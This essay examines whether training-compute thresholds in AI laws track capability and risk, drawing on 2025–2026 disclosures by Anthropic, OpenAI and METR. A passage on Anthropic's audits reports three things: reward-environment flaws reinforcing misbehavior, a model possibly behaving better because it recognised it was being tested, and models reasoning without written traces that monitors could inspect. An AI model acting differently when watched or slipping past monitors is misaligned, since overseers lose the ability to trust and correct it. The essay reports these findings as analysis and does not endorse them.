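Heim and Koessler advise regulators to count only pre-training compute, because developers produce many fine-tuned versions of each model and reporting each one again would be a heavy burden. The laws in the EU, California and New York count post-training compute too. The advice also assumes that pre-training still uses by far the largest share of training compute, but Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training for Grok 4.

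Heim and Koessler also predict that post-training will not let a model "skip multiple generations" and match models pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Both sides cite an estimate that such enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Hooker takes this as evidence of how much training compute leaves out, while Heim and Koessler conclude that the gain is limited. They suggest that regulators could set the compute threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. They add that the largest models can be enhanced too, and that some techniques work better on them, so the ranking of models by capability should change little.

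A tenfold margin would cover much of that range but not its upper end. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like an unenhanced one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* puts the gain from reasoning models at about tenfold on three science and mathematics benchmarks. If every developer adopts these techniques at once, the largest models stay ahead, but a small developer who adopts them early can overtake a larger one.

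Finally, Heim and Koessler expect any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. This matters because a regulator who reviews the threshold every few months can adjust it to a gradual change, but a sudden one would leave dangerous models uncovered by the law until the next review.

### What Heim has written since

Heim has kept the idea of a filter but changed much of the rest of the defence. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Heim, Alexander Erben, Max Negele and Jaime Sevilla write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. They point to models that reason at length before answering and to training on data that other models generate. The report is an imperfect guide to Heim's own view, since a co-author may not agree with every claim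 in it.

The report reverses the advice to count pre-training alone. By default, developers would count all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, at any stage, and computation that produces training material tied to the model's current state, such as the games a system plays against itself. The four authors write that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen how much compute developers would shift to post-training. They also observe that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation of gradual change.

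In reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler grant that neither government gave a clear scientific reason for its number and that smaller models will reach abilities that once took more compute. They would rely on the Commission's power to designate models to cover those smaller ones, and use the threshold only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. To do this, they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. The new threshold would need review almost immediately, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2026.

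The report also says the approach would fail if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. Capabilities could then rise a great deal while measured training compute barely increased. Lowering the threshold would cover many more models without reliably identifying the most capable. In 2025 the authors saw no sign of this shift.

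## What has been learned since 2024 about compute, capability and risk

In 2025 Heim and three co-authors had not yet seen capabilities rise much faster than measured training compute, but by December 2026 there was evidence of this shift. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models fall below the compute thresholds in California's and New York's laws, though some of them were at the frontier.

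### How fast the required compute falls

Heim's law-journal article estimates that better algorithms have the effect of doubling training compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025* gives a higher guess, about 4.5-fold a year, for practical tasks such as autonomous software engineering. It puts the gain for pretraining loss alone at somewhat under threefold a year, partly because developers had shifted their attention to reinforcement learning and better data.

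If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log 10 / log r years to fall tenfold. When r is 3, that is 1 / 0.477, or about 2.1 years. The same calculation applies to the American threshold in the time since President Biden's order of October 2023.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
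|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | about 6 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | about 3 × 10^24 |
| 4.5-fold | 1.5 years | about 9 × 10^23 |

Even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is higher than all three figures in the last column. The yearly rates are rough and differ between abilities. The calculation also holds capability constant, not danger, and nobody has shown that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 2023 methods would have been dangerous.

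### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish's statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated it the same day. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that many of the models used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the total includes post-training.

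Anthropic did not name the models or give a figure for each. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, says the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26. Nesov guesses that the models below that threshold include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If these guesses are right, some of Opus 4.8's capability came from a training run above the threshold, and the total for its own run understates the compute used to produce it.

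According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not deliberately slow its research. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the size of one training run would no longer indicate how capable the model was.

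The disclosure also shows that outsiders can badly misjudge training compute. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, which is at least three times too high if they are among those McCandlish meant. Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is easy to measure holds for the developer and for a regulator who can demand the developer's records, but not for anyone relying on public estimates.

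### Did OpenAI's models improve through compute or methods?

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen text from OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

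Either a sudden gain in algorithmic efficiency or a return to larger training runs would produce such a break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favors a mixture of the two, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity at once. This fits the record in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

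Outsiders don't know how much compute was used to train each model, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs. METR's analysis therefore doesn't settle whether compute has become a worse predictor of loss, but it is evidence against the view that pre-training had stopped producing gains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed to growing evidence that pre-training might be "hitting a wall", and warned that laws on frontier AI assumed more advanced abilities would come from pre-training. Pre-training has since produced further gains, at least at OpenAI, but the warning about the laws was sound, because much of the progress in the meantime came from other methods.

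### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 report the figures. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
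|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, with a clearly lower loss, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Kaplan attributes gains like o3's to large-scale reinforcement learning, and concludes that loss sets a rough lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

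Over a wider range, lower loss still goes with higher capability. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much lower loss (0.237) and a much higher capability score (179.4) than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But reinforcement learning grew over the same period, so the gain can't all be attributed to lower loss. METR also found no break in the capability indices to match the break in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a longer output, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays nearly the same.

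These figures undermine Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal loss, so their pre-training was probably similar. A regulator who followed the advice would therefore have treated them much alike and ranked o3 below GPT-4.5. The laws in Europe, California and New York partly avoid this mistake by counting post-training compute too.

But counting post-training compute as well as pre-training compute helps less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* illustrates this with costs. A developer who spent about $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older post-training methods could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training. The totals are $202 million and $22 million, about a ninefold difference between models that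 perform alike. The $2 million improved performance more when spent on reasoning training than on older methods, and a total of operations does not capture that.

### Compute spent after training

Inference compute further weakens the link between training compute and risk. Ord argued in 2025 that a model below the training compute threshold could match a larger one if its user paid for enough inference.

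Ord also gives reasons to expect limits to inference scaling. The user pays for the extra compute on every use, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all uses. The gains can also plateau. OpenAI's chart introducing o1 showed scores rising in a roughly straight line as inference compute grew about a hundredfold, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute again. Ord takes this line to be the middle of an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens.

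These limits are somewhat reassuring about widespread misuse by people with little money, but less so about a single attack, because a criminal group or a government may be willing to spend a lot to succeed once.

### From capability to harm

No published study appears to have measured whether training compute predicts actual harm. The evidence so far concerns loss and test scores. To test the link to harm, a study would need a record of harmful incidents, the training compute of each model involved, and some measure of how many people used the model and for what. Developers usually keep the compute figures secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) points out.

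Kaplan does provide some evidence on how models behave, and it complicates the idea that larger means riskier. Anthropic ran automated audits on four models that had gone through post-training together, and scored them for misaligned behavior, meaning conduct that departs from what their developer intended. Lower scores are better. From the smallest model to the largest, 机器之心 gives the scores as:

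- Claude Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Claude Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Claude Fable 5.2: 2.67

Kaplan's explanation is that models with stronger pre-training generalize better from the training meant to align them. Heavy reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior worse. Anthropic uses thousands of separate training environments, and a badly designed reward in any one of them can strengthen unwanted behavior. Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty environments. Two models trained with the same compute could therefore behave quite differently because of an error in one environment.

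Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the audit. Larger models may misbehave less often but be harder to catch. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives human and automated monitors less to inspect. A more capable model can also do more damage when it misbehaves. The audit scores do not measure the net effect on risk.

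Misuse depends even more on circumstances outside training. If a company serves a model behind filters and thieves run a stolen copy without them, the two copies took the same compute to train but pose very different risks. Nobody seems to have measured how much such safeguards, or society's defenses, weaken the relationship between compute and harm. On this point, Hooker, who has a low opinion of compute as a predictor of risk, and Heim and Koessler, who rate it slightly higher, are still relying on judgment.

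According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, because they relied only on the threshold of 10^26. This single case shows that a model below the threshold can be involved in an incident regulators would want to know about, but not how often that happens or whether models above the threshold cause more trouble.

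### The dispute over 10^25 or 10^26

Anthropic supported California's threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold is far below the frontier and will cover start-ups.

Whether 10^25 FLOP is far below the frontier depends on whether "frontier" means the largest training runs or the most capable models. Sacks has a point about the largest runs, since Nesov supposes that Fable 5 may have taken about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times Anthropic's proposed threshold. But McCandlish's disclosure means that some of the most capable models took less than 10^26, so any of those above 10^25 exceed it by less than a factor of ten. A regulator who wants to examine the most capable models can't assume that they used the most compute.

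Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If lawmakers define "large" by something like the $500 million revenue test in California and New York, most start-ups would be exempt however much compute they used. The worry about start-ups would be well founded if the rule used compute alone. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a run of 10^25 FLOP now costs a few million dollars, which many venture-funded companies can afford.

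Anthropic has an interest here, since established companies can afford compliance more easily than challengers. McCandlish replies that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and that the threshold would therefore cover more of its models. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without rivals' figures.

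A test of developer size has another advantage if Kaplan is right that research depends on total compute while single runs stay modest. Revenue or research spending would then be a better guide to who can advance the frontier than the size of any one run. But a size test excludes small developers by design, so it would miss one that used an efficient method to build a dangerous model. A revenue test would also miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale.

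The companies' own proposals rely on measures of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each developer to cross them only when its ability to monitor models has improved enough. Kaplan objects that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the final phase of pre-training runs, because customers don't pay for low loss. A limit on loss might also push developers toward smaller base models with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the companies would check the results.

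### How the 2024 predictions fared

Hooker was right that fixed limits would go out of date. Hooker expected smaller models to catch up with the frontier, and the disclosure goes further by showing that a leading company has been advancing the frontier with models below the American threshold. It also weakens the case for raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, which Heim later co-wrote a recommendation to do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would then have been below the threshold, and the Commission would have had to designate them one by one.

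Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but the evidence since then counts against this, at least for capability. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, a month after their paper. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capability index have since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Their prediction that post-training would not let a model skip several generations has held up better. Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold saving in compute is within the range of 5 to 20 that both sides cited in 2024, and developers can apply the same methods to larger models. But combined with several years of better pre-training, a tenfold saving is enough to bring frontier models below a fixed compute threshold.

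Neither side's record removes the practical advantages of compute. Duties based on training compute can begin before the training run does, whereas pretraining loss is available only after pretraining, and a capability score only after most of the remaining work. Developers now have internal models well ahead of the ones they sell. 机器之心 reports that the strongest model Anthropic was using internally in November scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Someone could steal such a model, or it could misbehave inside the company, before any duties that begin at release apply.

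A compute threshold also still excludes most small developers, even without a revenue test. Nesov estimates that the newest methods make training about three times as efficient. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a newcomer using those methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. The final training run alone would cost roughly $35 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, adjusted for cheaper chips.
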